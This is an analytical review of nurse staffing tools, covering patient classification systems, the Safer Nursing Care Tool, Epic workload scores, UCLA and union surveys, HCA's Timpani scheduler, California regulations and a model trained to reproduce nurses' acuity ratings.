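The ward would employ about 38 people under Medicus and about 64 under PRN80. The 26 extra posts would provide 113 more hours of nursing a day, or nearly five more people on duty at all times. Some of the patients were in critical care, so all five figures are probably high for an ordinary ward. But an earlier study by O'Brien-Pallas and other colleagues, covering 2,002 patient-days on seven units, also found a large gap. PRN gave an average of 9.06 hours per patient per day, Medicus 6.63 and GRASP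 6.57. On the 25-bed ward, choosing PRN over GRASP would add about 14 posts.

Because the five systems' estimates were highly correlated, the researchers could write equations that predict one system's hours from another's. A hospital could use these equations to compare its costs with those of a hospital that uses a different system. The equations cannot show which system estimates the right number of hours.

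Two tools can classify the same patients differently even if they allow the same hours for each level of care. In *Comparison of patient classification systems for dimensioning nursing staff*, researchers rated 260 patients on a 45-bed Brazilian ward with Perroca and Fugulin, two tools that the country's nursing council recommends, making 1,248 ratings with each. For both tools they used the council's standard times, such as 4 hours a day for minimum care and 6 for intermediate care. Minimum care accounted for 54.5% of the Fugulin ratings and 6.6% of the Perroca ratings. Perroca covers emotional support, health education and the planning of care, which Fugulin does not, and its intermediate level starts at 13 points instead of 15.

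As a result, the ward's estimated need was 236 hours of nursing a day and 53 staff with Fugulin, but 298 hours and 67 staff with Perroca. The ward employed 60, so a manager could have argued for seven fewer staff or seven more, depending on which of the two recommended tools they used.

In the same study, reliability depended heavily on preparation. When the raters first tried the tools on 15 patients, they agreed on 67% of Fugulin assessments and 60% of Perroca assessments. After they discussed the items and settled on common interpretations, agreement rose to 93.3% for both. The two tools still gave very different totals. Agreement may also be lower in everyday use than in a study. Griffiths and colleagues cite Dutch researchers who had trouble achieving satisfactory reliability when they prepared university hospitals for RAFAELA, even though the staff broadly supported the system.

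### Five decades of reviews

In 1973 Aydelotte reviewed the literature on nurse staffing methods, with a bibliography of over 1,000 studies, and concluded that "all are weak". Griffiths and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in their 2020 scoping review. Among 392 recent sources they found 37 relevant studies, 13 of which developed a new tool or adapted an existing one. Only four compared different approaches. They found no substantial evidence for choosing any tool over another, and no study of the running costs of a tool or the money it saves.

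They found that tools that take more aspects of care into account tend to produce higher requirements. One new system, with extra categories and revised timings, gave an estimate twice as high as the simpler system it was compared with. Simple tools may miss real work, or more detailed ones may count some work twice. Comparing the tools with each other can't show which explanation is right.

The times behind the scores are also less exact than they look. In a Belgian study that the review describes, the middle half of the times for settling a bedridden patient ran from 5 minutes to almost 26. A tool that uses one average time for this task could be about right for a whole ward over a month but badly wrong for one shift. Few developers publish the spread, and the review found that many set their times wholly or partly by expert consensus.

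Researchers often test a tool's validity by correlating its scores with another measure. In all but one of the recent studies that did this, the other measure was in effect a professional's judgement of how much nursing the patients required. Sometimes the tool is linked to this judgement only through earlier studies. Chubbs reports that when Halloran used Medicus in 1985, the evidence for its validity was two pilot studies in which its scores correlated at 0.92 and 0.85 with nurses' estimates of direct care time. In 1992 Phillips and colleagues relied on Halloran's work to assume that Medicus was valid, and compared a newer index with it. Medicus also had the lowest total in the five-system comparison, and its high correlation with nurses' estimates is no evidence that its hours were enough.

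*Workload scoring systems in the Intensive Care* (2020) reviewed 71 articles and found 27 scoring systems that convert a score into nursing time. Here too, researchers had tested more systems against another system (59%) than against measured time (26%). The Nursing Activities Score performed best, but the review describes even the objective tests' results as moderate. Researchers mostly checked the final step, from a score to a number of patients per nurse, against other systems or the hospital's actual staffing plan. Agreement with the plan shows that a tool can reproduce the staffing a hospital already chose, even if that staffing was always too low.

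In a 1994 review, Edwardson and Giovannetti asked, "have predetermined staffing levels altered the outcome of the workload measurement systems?" Griffiths and Saville quote the question in *Tools & systems to determine nurse staffing requirements* (2019), an early version of the scoping review. They thought the answer might well be yes, despite the tools' apparent objectivity. The 2020 review lists the question among those that remain largely unanswered.

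These studies offer indirect evidence. Patients do better when staffing rises above the level that RAFAELA treats as optimal, which comes from nurses' judgements. This may be because nurses based their idea of "enough" on the staffing they were used to, or because extra nurses always do some good, even if the original judgement was sound.

A tool's timings could also reflect past staffing, if the observed wards were short of nurses. Wards must meet a quality standard before they supply observations for the SNCT. That should exclude the worst-staffed wards, but nurses on the others may still give less care than patients need.

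### The Safer Nursing Care Tool in four hospitals

Griffiths and colleagues carried out the first independent evaluation of the SNCT. They used a year of data from 2017 for 81 medical and surgical wards in a university hospital, two general hospitals and a specialist cancer hospital. They examined how precisely the ratings determine a ward's establishment, and whether nurses report more problems when a ward has fewer staff than the tool recommends.

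For the first question, they drew 1,000 random samples of 20 days, the recommended minimum, from each ward's ratings and calculated the establishment from each sample. The 95% confidence interval extended an average of 4.1% either side of the mean, ranging from 0.6% to 13.5% across wards. For the 31-post ward in the earlier example, 4.1% is about 1.3 posts.

The average interval was 2.9 posts wide. With 40 days of ratings, most wards had an interval no wider than two posts. Even with 180 days, 24 of the 77 wards with enough data had an interval wider than one post. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the ratings they already collect every day instead of relying on a short audit twice a year.

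Sampling more days cannot correct ratings that are too low all year. The sampling error is also small compared with the effect of the choice of tool, which made a difference of 26 posts in the five-system comparison.

For the second question, the researchers calculated each day's requirement from the SNCT ratings, added hours for patients who needed one-to-one supervision, and compared the total with the hours on the electronic roster. Whenever shift leaders entered ratings, they also reported whether the last shift had enough nursing staff to provide quality care, whether necessary care was left undone because there were too few staff, and whether staff missed breaks for the same reason.

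The shift leaders reported enough staff on 78% of shifts overall, ranging from 24% to 100% across individual wards. They reported care left undone on 5% of shifts and missed breaks on 5%.

The main analysis of "enough staff for quality" covered 22,364 ward-days. For each hour per patient day that registered nurse staffing fell below the requirement, the odds of a shift leader reporting enough staff were 11% lower (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.92). The odds of care left undone were 14% higher (1.14, 1.08 to 1.20) and those of missed breaks 12% higher. Shortfalls of nursing assistants had similar effects.

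These results are statistically clear, but the relationship is weak. One hour per patient day on a 25-bed ward is 25 hours of nursing, more than three full shifts. An odds ratio of 0.89 lowers the share of shifts with enough staff from the average of 78% to about 76%. The wards required an average of 7.2 hours per patient day, and at the average staff mix registered nurses would supply about 4 of those hours. If the relationship held that far, shift leaders on a ward missing half its registered nurses would still report enough staff on about 74% of shifts, which is hard to believe.

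Measurement error probably explains part of it. The shortfall was measured over 24 hours, but the question was about one shift. On several wards in one hospital, staff had entered yes and no the wrong way round, apparently because of a mistake in training. The researchers corrected what they could and got much the same results when they excluded that hospital, but they acknowledge that other errors may have made the relationship look weaker than it is. Shift leaders may also judge "enough" by what is normal on their ward, in which case those on a ward that is always short would report fewer problems than it has.

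The tool also missed some sources of work. At the same shortfall, the odds of nurses reporting enough staff were 46% lower on surgical wards than on medical or mixed ones. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the levels leave out extra work that surgery brings, such as arranging transport and escorting patients.

Three of the four hospitals had average staffing within 8% of the SNCT requirement. Some of this closeness may reflect past use of the tool rather than its accuracy, because two of the four had already been using it in their staffing reviews. The fourth, a cancer hospital, had 50% more staff than the SNCT requirement. The comparison cannot show whether the hospital was generously staffed or the tool underestimates its patients' needs.

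### No sign of a sufficient level

Griffiths and colleagues found that shift leaders' reports kept improving at about the same rate above the recommended staffing level as below it. If the recommended level were enough to meet patients' needs, reported problems should fall as staffing rises to that level and then flatten out. The researchers tested for such a bend by adding a squared term to their models. For care left undone, the term was statistically significant for registered nurses, but it did not clearly improve the model or show a threshold. For the other two questions, it was not significant.

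The odds ratios can't show whether the SNCT recommends enough nurses. Suppose the tool recommended one hour per patient day too few on every ward. Every true shortfall would be an hour larger than the calculated one, but the differences between days would be the same, and so would the odds ratio. Only a bend in the line could have indicated the right level. The researchers conclude that the SNCT provides a measure of workload, but that there is no evidence that its recommended levels are optimal.

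The lack of a bend does not show that the levels are too low either. Each ward may have a point beyond which more nurses make little difference, and if that point varies between wards, analysing them together could produce a nearly straight line. The researchers also did not ask whether a shift had more staff than it needed.

### When one nurse gives both answers

Shift leaders both rated the patients and judged whether staffing was adequate. A leader who had a bad shift might rate the patients as needier and also report too few nurses, which would link the two measures even if the patients were no needier than usual. Griffiths and colleagues accept that this could have caused some bias, but argue that it is unlikely to fully explain the findings because counting the patients at each level is very different from judging whether staffing was adequate.

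The study's design gives them some further support. The hours worked came from the roster and the number of patients from the hospital's administrative system, so shift leaders controlled only part of the calculated shortfall. The analysis also paired each day's ratings with the answers entered the following morning, when a different person may have been in charge. Inflated ratings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole relationship. The reply does not address a bias that all shift leaders share, such as being used to too few staff.

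Hong, Chung and Jo (2023), in *Relationships between Alternative Nurse Staffing Level Measurements and Nurses' Perceptions*, separated patient scores from nurses' views more fully. For four weeks, night nurses on six wards of a Korean hospital scored every patient on a list of 34 nursing activities, and head nurses checked the scores. Meanwhile, nurses on all shifts filled in anonymous questionnaires about staffing, their own fatigue and the quality of care. Statistical models that used the patient scores explained 19% to 31% of the variation in the nurses' answers, compared with 14% to 18% for models that used only the number of patients per nurse. The patient scores seem to capture some aspect of workload that the number of patients per nurse does not.

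Hong and colleagues' estimate of nursing hours suggested that staffing levels were sufficient, but the nurses rated them as too low. To convert scores into hours, the researchers had observers record what nurses on the same six wards were doing every ten minutes, then calculated the average nursing time for each group of patients. By this measure, the patients required an average of 7.63 hours of work per nurse per day, which fits into an eight-hour shift. On a scale from −10 (far too many nurses) to +10 (far too few), with 0 as optimal, the nurses rated staffing at an average of 3.4 on weekdays and 1.7 at weekends.

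The calculation could hardly have shown a general shortage, because it derived the hours "required" from the hours these nurses had been able to give. It can still identify days that were busier than usual.

### What the newest instruments test

Dellesjö, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, developed a Swedish tool with 67 items, divided into basic and advanced nursing care. Three registered nurses and three assistant nurses helped set the weights by consensus, without using timings. Ten nursing staff then judged whether the items were relevant, which gave the tool a *content validity* score of 0.95 out of 1.

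The same ten people rated 25 written cases. Reliability was 0.955 for basic care and 0.905 for advanced care, on a measure that, unlike ordinary correlation, is lowered when some raters score consistently higher than others. But these figures are for the average of all ten raters' scores, which is much more reliable than one person's score. The standard conversion formula gives about 0.68 and 0.49 for a single rater. In practice, at least two staff members rate each patient together, so reliability on a ward is probably between the single-rater and ten-rater figures.

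Dellesjö and colleagues also checked whether the tool's scores differed between wards known to have different patients. As they had predicted, patients on a medical and stroke ward scored higher for basic care than those on a cardiac ward, and the cardiac patients scored higher for advanced care than orthopaedic patients. However, the wards' staffing budgets differed in the same direction. The medical and stroke ward had 1.3 assistant nurses per bed and the cardiac ward 1.1. The cardiac ward had 1.25 registered nurses per bed and the orthopaedic ward 0.8.

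These results are consistent with a score that measured need, but also with one that partly reflected how much care the staff could give. A third comparison is slightly reassuring, because stroke patients at two hospitals had similar scores for basic care although one ward had more assistant nurses per bed.

*Validation of the Gaslini Pediatric Nursing Score©* (Da Rin Della Mora, Calza and colleagues, 2026) compared a tool with the judgement of the nurse using it at an Italian children's hospital. Pairs of nurses independently assessed 192 patients on 17 units, with each pair's assessments no more than two hours apart. Each nurse first rated the overall complexity of the patient's nursing on a four-point scale, then filled in the tool, which also has four levels. The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

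Two nurses using the tool agreed well, with a kappa of 0.785. Agreement between a nurse's own judgement and the same nurse's tool result was much lower, with a kappa of 0.300, or 0.523 when near misses counted as partial agreement. One reason may be that the tool covers ten areas of need and uses the highest level in any of them, so a single intervention can decide the result. The researchers do not consider the tool's validity established and call for a comparison with an external measure.

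Other recent work combines similar checks with timings of care. *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts* introduces a ten-item yes-or-no form with a reported content validity of 0.94 and internal consistency of 0.97, meaning that patients who score on one item tend to score on the others. The researchers used observed care times to convert the scores into numbers of patients per nurse. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* combines the Medicus classification with timings of nurses' activities.

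None of these tests compares scores from well-staffed and short-staffed days. The Swedish raters worked from written cases with no time limit, so they could not miss anything because they were too busy to examine a patient. The Italian pairs rated real patients, but both nurses worked the same shift, so any shortage would have affected both. A hospital could test for understaffing bias by pairing a ward nurse with an outside rater who has time to examine each patient, and checking whether the gap between their scores grows when the ward is short of staff.

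## Scores computed from charting, compared with what nurses report

When software computes scores from nurses' charting, no person can adjust them for care that patients needed but did not get. Researchers have rarely evaluated these scores. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores* (Womack, Warren and colleagues, 2021) tested one such score and found few other published studies. Much of the other evidence comes from asking nurses whether the score is right, and a hospital and a union that asked got very different answers.

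### How the points add up

The score that Womack and colleagues studied is part of Epic, a widely used record system. The software has many rules, each of which adds points when something appears in the patient's record, such as an assessment, a medicine, a wound, a drain, a breathing tube or help with daily activities. Admissions and discharges also add points. Orders and nurses' notes determine how often a task counts. A patient's total changes as staff enter new information, and a nurse's score is the sum of their patients' scores.

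The points have no unit and no maximum. To turn them into staff numbers, a hospital has to decide how many points one nurse can handle. The easiest way is to divide a typical day's points by the number of nurses who worked that day, but this assumes that there were enough nurses.

Suppose each of 20 patients on a ward has 42 points: 12 for an order for two-hourly observations, 6 for a charted drip, 10 for a charted dressing and 14 for charted help with washing and toileting. The hospital allows one nurse for every 120 points, so the ward's 840 points give it seven nurses. The software counts the points for the night shift at four in the afternoon. One busy day, the nurses do all the usual work, but for five of the patients they don't chart the dressing or the help with washing and toileting until six. The software therefore counts only 720 points, and the ward gets six nurses for the night.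 The charts are complete by evening, so anyone who audits them the next day will find nothing missing.

### A hidden score on six units

Womack and colleagues tested Epic's score at a large American teaching hospital over 12 weeks ending in October 2018. The hospital had just installed the tool and was using the vendor's recommended rules unchanged. For each nurse, the researchers added up the patients' scores from the start of the shift. About four hours later, a colleague asked the nurse how much they agreed that their assignment had been appropriate, considering both the number of patients and the care those patients required. Nurses could not see the score, so it could not influence their answers.

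The study collected 2,521 pairs of scores and answers from 454 nurses. If the score measures workload, nurses with higher scores should be less satisfied with their assignments. The correlation between score and satisfaction was negative but weak on every unit.

| Unit | Paired observations | Nurses who agreed the assignment was appropriate | Average score per nurse | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
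| Children's intensive care | 733 | 94.7% | 476 | −0.23 |
| Adult medical intensive care | 683 | 93.9% | 328 | −0.19 |
| Mother and baby | 462 | 92.6% | 312 | −0.15 |
| Labour and delivery | 238 | 98.3% | 96 | −0.09 |
| Children's ward | 223 | 90.6% | 359 | −0.15 |
| Adult ward | 182 | 91.8% | 554 | −0.13 |

The correlations for labour and delivery and for the adult ward were not statistically significant. Even the strongest correlation, −0.23, means the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

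The averages also show that points do not mean the same thing on different units. Nurses on the adult ward had 554 points on average and those in adult intensive care had 328, but about the same share of each group thought their assignment was appropriate. Each ward nurse's points came from four or five patients, compared with one or two in intensive care. If a hospital moved nurses to the units with the most points per nurse, it would take them from intensive care.

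Such weak correlations could mean that the score is poor, but there are several other possible explanations. One is that nurses' answers hardly varied. Three-quarters were "strongly agree", the most favourable of six options. This limits how strong a correlation can be, but not by enough to explain the result, because a score that ranked the nurses perfectly would still have a correlation of about −0.75 with answers distributed like these. A bigger problem is that very few answers were unfavourable, only about four of 238 in labour and delivery and about 15 of 182 on the adult ward. That is too few to tell whether the score can identify an overloaded nurse.

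Nurses may have been satisfied because the charge nurses, who typically assign patients to nurses, had shared out the work well. If so, the real differences in workload between colleagues were small, and much of the difference in their scores would be error. A charge nurse might also give the most demanding patients to an experienced nurse who can manage them. In either case the correlation would be weak even if the score was a reasonable measure of the whole unit's work.

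Late charting could also weaken the correlation, because the score at the start of a shift depends heavily on what the previous shift charted. If the night nurses had no time to chart, the day nurse takes over patients who have low scores but need a lot of work. That nurse will probably give an unfavourable answer, although low scores are expected to go with favourable ones. Womack and colleagues list delayed charting among their possible explanations, along with changes in the work during the four hours before nurses answered, and work missing from the record, such as answering call bells.

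The nurses' answers may be too favourable. Nurses gave them aloud to a colleague, and Womack and colleagues cite earlier research showing that nursing culture values being able to cope with one's patients. On night shifts only charge nurses collected the answers, so a nurse who criticised an assignment was often speaking to the person who had probably made it.

Staff also collected answers on only 34 to 61 of 82 possible days, depending on the unit. The researchers assumed the gaps were random, but if nobody had time to ask on the worst days, the study left out the shifts when late charting was most likely to distort the score.

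Most of these problems would make a good score look weak, so the study does not show that Epic's score is poor. Womack and colleagues conclude that the score provides useful information but that hospitals need clinical judgement to interpret it.

### A yearly check by nurses who can see the score

Nurses at UCLA Health in California can see each patient's workload score in the electronic record. UCLA Health introduced the score in 2021 and has asked nurses about its accuracy every year since. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes the early 2024 check. Nurses ranked their patients that day from most to least difficult and reported each patient's score, and the organisers compared the order of the scores with the nurses' rankings.

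Of 1,467 surveys, 174 showed a mismatch, so about 88% matched. The match rate was nearly the same in intensive care, on general wards and in maternity care, and it was above UCLA's internal benchmark of 80%. But in the first year 98% of surveys had matched, so the share of mismatches had grown about sixfold.

Ida Anderson, a director of nursing at UCLA, thinks the rate fell because nurses had thought of other things they needed to document. If so, the nurses had become better at checking the score, and the score didn't necessarily get worse. Nurses may instead have changed how they chart, or trusted the software more when it was new. The yearly percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

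Twenty-six nurses volunteered to examine the charts for causes of individual mismatches. They found late or missing charting, uncharted emotional support and care management, medicines or transfusions that had finished, and patients who had arrived, moved or gone home. Late charting therefore did distort scores at UCLA, which did not publish how many mismatches each cause explained. Some errors may have made scores too high, for example if a patient still had points for a finished transfusion.

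The check compares only how patients are ranked, so it would miss an error that lowered every score, such as when a nurse on a short-staffed ward falls behind on charting for all their patients equally. It is therefore better at finding patients whose scores are out of line with their neighbours' than at finding bias caused by understaffing.

Two details of the design also make the scores more likely to match the nurses' rankings. Nurses could see the scores when they ranked their patients, which may have moved their rankings closer to the software's. An intensive care nurse in California has at most two patients, so even random scores would match the nurse's ranking of a pair half the time.

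### What union members said

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024 and received over 2,300 responses. Half of these nurses said their employer used software that analyses electronic records to determine patients' acuity and predict how many hours of nursing they will need. This description covers both scoring systems with points set by experts and models learned from data. Of the nurses whose employers used such software, 69% said their own assessments did not match its results. These were about 800 nurses, or 35% of all respondents.

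Hwang (2024), in *Risky Business*, an article in the union's magazine, writes that 29% of nurses in the survey "could not override the system" when they disagreed with it. According to the union's announcement, this figure relates to facilities that use devices to capture images and sounds from patients, for purposes such as scoring pain and assessing wounds. The article gives it straight after the results on acuity scores, so it is easy to misread as one of them. For scores that predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not make changes. The union gave no figure for acuity scores used in staffing.

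The union has a stake in the survey's findings, which it published alongside a call for an immediate pause in introducing AI in health care. National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* argues that acuity measurements should be based on a nurse's hands-on assessment. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* reports that the union's concerns go back to the early 2000s and that it does not rule out AI helping its members. Members who dislike the software may have been more likely to respond, and the announcement includes no response rate.

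Even so, the union's 69% and UCLA's 88% could both be accurate. UCLA counted matches for individual patients on one day, whereas the union asked nurses about their experience in general. Suppose a score matches the nurse's view for 88% of patients, and mismatches occur at random. A nurse with four patients would then see at least one mismatch on 40% of shifts. Over three shifts with different patients each time, 78% of nurses would see at least one. If nurses answered the union with a recent mismatch in mind, a tool that performed as well as UCLA's could produce a figure of 69%.

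The questions differed too. UCLA asked about the ranking of patients by difficulty, and a nurse can agree with the software's ranking but still think the patients need more hours than it predicts. UCLA also reviews its tool every year with its nurses' help, while the union's members work at many hospitals, some of which may do much less. Neither figure measures how far off the estimated hours are.

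### Reports of missing points

Individual nurses describe work that the scores might miss. In Hwang's article, Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco, says that she teaches patients throughout their stay, but that Epic awards education points only when a patient has an active discharge. Other Kaiser nurses say that Epic does not properly account for continuous bladder irrigation, which requires them to keep going back to the patient's room. Craig Cedotal, who treats children with cancer, describes hours of preparing and double-checking chemotherapy before the child arrives, none of which affects staffing. He calls the score "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a reflection of what nurses need.

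Hwang also reports a complaint about timing. Nurses say the systems analyse charting every four to five hours to predict staffing for the next shift. The neurological intensive care unit where Allysha Shin works, at Keck Medicine in Los Angeles, can get six to eight admissions in one shift. After the hospital switched to Oracle's Clairvia system, nurses saw cuts in the hours of the extra nurses who help with such surges. Shin says managers told nurses that staffing would cover only the patients present at the time.

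Someone could check Capistrano's account by reading the software's rules for when education earns points. If she is right, that one case shows that the score leaves out some work. It does not show that the ward is understaffed, because the hospital may have allowed for uncharted work when it set how many points a nurse can handle. But an allowance based on an average ward would be too small for Cedotal's, where nurses do an unusual amount of preparation that earns no points.

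Case reports also cannot show how common a problem is, or whether scores are too low on average. Nurses have much more reason to report a score that is too low than one that is too high. Surveys reach more people and can show that dissatisfaction is widespread, but they are skewed the same way if unhappy nurses are more likely to respond.

Neither kind of evidence can confirm the cause the union suggests. Cathy Kennedy, one of its vice presidents at the time, described a "vicious cycle" in which low scores lead to too few nurses, who then cannot chart in real time, as in the invented example of the ward that lost a nurse for the night. To test this, a hospital would need to compare charting times and scores on shifts with different numbers of nurses.

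### Timpani, a scheduler that does not read charts

By late 2026, much of the public argument was about the scheduling software Timpani. HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital group in the United States, developed it with the data company Palantir, 828newsNOW reports. HCA says more than 130 of its hospitals use Timpani, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story.

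The story covers *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Wells and Park gathered nurses' experiences through focus groups and a workshop, then examined Timpani, Epic's charting software and a device for monitoring patients. Some participating nurses said that a scheduling program had made them work six shifts in a row.

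The AI Now report has limited bearing on workload scores. Wells and Park left out long-standing scoring tools in which experts set the points, which seems to exclude scores like the one Womack and colleagues tested. Their opening story, in which a nurse spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system, is a fictional composite of several people's experiences. They also cite the union's 2024 survey as evidence that nurses have to use untested tools, so the report and the survey are not independent evidence on that point.

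*HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports complaints about staffing and ignored shift preferences at several HCA locations. In August, nurses protested against Palantir in Asheville, North Carolina. *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* (Cardinal & Pine, 2026) quotes Rebecca Speas, a cardiac nurse, who said that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" and fails to consider nurses' specialised training. However, her hospital does not use Timpani, so she was probably relying on accounts from nurses elsewhere. HCA nurses planned another protest in Tampa, Florida, on 2 December to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir, according to *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (WGCU, 2026).

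HCA's spokesperson in Asheville replied that the union describes Timpani inaccurately. She said that nurses helped create it, that nurses and nurse leaders use it as a resource, and that it "does not independently make scheduling decisions or use patient data". But the union, National Nurses United, said in an August press release that Timpani removes hospitals' local managers from staffing decisions.

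Earlier descriptions partly support HCA. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules* says that someone reviews each schedule the software generates. In HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), a nursing director describes reviewing the schedules for accuracy. But a manager who reviews a schedule may still accept nearly all of it. Figures on how often managers change the number of nurses Timpani recommends would be better evidence of who decides.

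The company also says the software met 98% of nurses' requests for days off. That is compatible with the complaint about six shifts in a row, since a nurse could get every requested day off and still work six straight shifts in between.

The statement that Timpani uses no patient data needs some qualification. HCA says the software uses forecasts of patient volume, according to 828newsNOW. Justice writes in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* that it accounts for expected patient demand when helping nurse leaders forecast staffing needs. HCA may mean that Timpani uses only the expected number of patients, not their individual records.

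If so, late charting cannot lower Timpani's estimate and nurses cannot raise it by charting more, so the loop described above would not arise in that form. But a forecast of 20 patients is the same whether they are seriously ill or nearly ready to go home, so without other information the software could not send more nurses to the sicker group. HCA also needs a figure for nurses per patient to turn the forecast into a schedule, and none of these accounts explains where that figure comes from. If it comes from past staffing, an old shortage could continue even if charting plays no part.

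### A legal duty to review the score with bedside nurses

California requires hospitals to check their patient classification systems with the nurses who use them. The California Code of Regulations' *Patient Classification System* (1996) requires each system to include a way to predict each patient's nursing requirements. The hospital must also be able to test, at least once a year, whether the amount of care it allows for each category of patient is accurate.

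A second regulation, *Nursing Service Staff* (2003), requires the system to reflect a registered nurse's assessment of what patients need. At least once a year, a committee must review whether the system "accurately measures patient care needs". At least half the committee's members must be registered nurses who provide direct care. If the committee finds the system needs adjusting, the hospital must adjust it within 30 days. All interested staff must also have a way to comment on the system and the staffing plan.

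The regulation leaves room for argument about scores computed from charting, because a nurse's charted observations are assessments, but the software's rules turn them into an amount of work. When Keck Medicine introduced Clairvia, nurses demanded a written commitment. Hwang reports that they were preparing to picket when managers issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the nursing hours a patient needs.

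The state also sets minimum staffing. On medical and surgical wards, each licensed nurse may have no more than five patients at any time, which works out at 4.8 hours per patient day. California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022) explains that the state health department checks these ratios and also reviews the classification system, which may require additional staff. If a score is too low, a ward can therefore miss out on extra nurses, but the hospital cannot lawfully staff it below the minimum.

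The regulations do not specify what the committee should compare the system with. They also call the yearly review a check of "reliability", so a hospital could test how consistently nurses use the system and never test its validity. The City of San Francisco's (2023) policy for one of its public hospitals requires each registered nurse to show their skill with the classification system every year, through four record audits or a test on four example patients. The audits and the test check only whether nurses apply the system correctly.

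California hospitals already keep some of the data they would need for a better test. For every shift, they must document the staff that the classification system required, the staff who worked and the difference. A review committee could check whether mismatches like those at UCLA are more common on short-staffed shifts. It should identify those shifts by the number of patients per nurse rather than by the documented difference, because a system that underestimates need will make a short-staffed shift look adequately staffed.

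## Models trained to reproduce nurses' ratings

A hospital that wants software to replace its nurses' daily ratings can train a model to predict several years of past ratings from other data. Meredith did this with SNCT ratings from one English hospital. The model's estimates were fairly close to the nurses' ratings, so how well it estimates need depends on how good those ratings were.

### The data and the model

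Between February 2017 and February 2020, nurses on 44 wards made 71,027 ward assessments containing about 1.5 million ratings of individual patients. The wards included eight admission units and four wards with high-care beds, but no intensive care. Each assessment gave only the number of patients at each level, so Meredith used admission records to work out who had been on the ward at the time.

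The model's inputs describe those patients as a group. They include age, transfers, the first early warning score, the share who were men, the share who had come from an operating theatre that day, and the shares with conditions such as kidney disease, dementia and incontinence. Another input marks admission units, for which the SNCT has separate, higher multipliers. The label is the SNCT's staffing figure, in WTE per patient.

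Meredith used a *generalised additive model*, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the values read from the curves. The curves need not be straight, so ten extra years of average age can add more to the estimate on a ward of older patients than on a ward of younger ones. Meredith fitted the model to a random three-quarters of the assessments and tested it on the remaining 11,592.

### The errors on a 20-patient ward

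The table converts the test results into posts for a ward of 20 patients, and into hours using the method from the SNCT example.

| Measure | WTE per patient | Posts for 20 patients | Nursing hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requirement | 1.64 | 32.8 | 144 |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 0.078 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Limits of agreement (95% of assessments) | ±0.21 | ±4.2 | ±18 |

The average error is 4.9% of the requirement, or slightly less than one nurse's shift. About one estimate in 20 is wrong by more than 18 hours a day, roughly two and a half shifts. Meredith points out that 95% of the model's estimates were within 14% of the nurses' figure and that RAFAELA accepts staffing within 15% of measured demand, though 15% is almost five posts on this ward.

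The ratings also varied little, which makes an error of 4.9% easier to achieve. On general and high-care wards, nurses placed 59% of patients at level 1b. The model explained 65% of the variation in the label, and its root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.106 WTE per patient. These figures imply that always guessing the average would have given a root mean square error of about 0.18. Compared with guessing the average, the model reduces the error on the 20-patient ward from 3.6 posts to 2.1.

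Some of that improvement has little to do with patients, because the model had partly learned which set of multipliers the SNCT uses. The input that contributed most was the marker for admission units, where the tool itself adds about 10% to staffing.

The random split also made the test easier. Half the patients stayed more than four days, and nurses rated their wards repeatedly, so the fitting and test data had many patients in common. A test on a later year or another hospital would be stricter, and Meredith says the model needs checking on other hospitals' data.

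Across all the test assessments, the model's average was almost the same as the nurses'. But the model tended to underestimate high workloads, especially on the surgical high-care and kidney transplant units. Meredith suggests that managers consider adjusting any estimate that is above 1.75 WTE per patient or is for a ward with high-care beds. A hospital that used the unadjusted figures to divide a fixed number of nurses would take nursing hours from some of its sickest patients.

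### The wards and assessments that dropped out

For 32% of the assessments, the number of patients the nurses had rated did not match the number in the admission records. Meredith excluded these, leaving 48,493 assessments. The median requirement barely changed, from 1.63 to 1.65 WTE per patient, which Meredith takes as a sign that the exclusion caused no systematic bias.

That check compares the ratings but not the shifts they came from. The two numbers are most likely to differ when patients are arriving and leaving, or when a nurse enters the ratings late. Both probably happen more on busy shifts, so the model may have learned mainly from calmer ones.

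On each of two wards, more than a third of the estimates fell outside the limits of agreement, far more than on any other ward. Meredith also removed both wards and refitted the model, so the errors in the table apply only to the other 42.

The two were the private patient unit, where the model's estimates were higher than the nurses', and surgical high care, where they were lower. Meredith thinks the model lacked information about operations, so it could not allow for the private patients being fitter or for the high-care patients having had major surgery.

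This explanation is plausible, but a study that treats nurses' ratings as the truth has to count every disagreement as the model's mistake. Suppose the nurses on one ward had got used to being short-staffed and rated their patients' needs too low. The model, having also learned from other wards, would rate those needs higher than the nurses did. The ward would look like an outlier, and researchers would have the same reason to exclude it. A hospital could instead respond to such a disagreement by having someone from outside the ward rate the patients again.

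### Whether automation would be objective

Staffing managers at several hospitals told Meredith they doubted the accuracy of ward nurses' ratings. According to the study, an automated system "would be objective and eliminate or reduce a source of bias". It would certainly be consistent, because the same data always produce the same estimate, whoever is in charge of the shift.

A model trained on several nurses' ratings would also even out differences between them. If one shift leader always puts two patients in 20 at level 1b who belong at level 0, and another makes the opposite mistake, their totals for the same ward differ by 2.9 posts with the 2013 multipliers. A model fitted to both nurses' ratings would give a total midway between theirs, close to the right figure.

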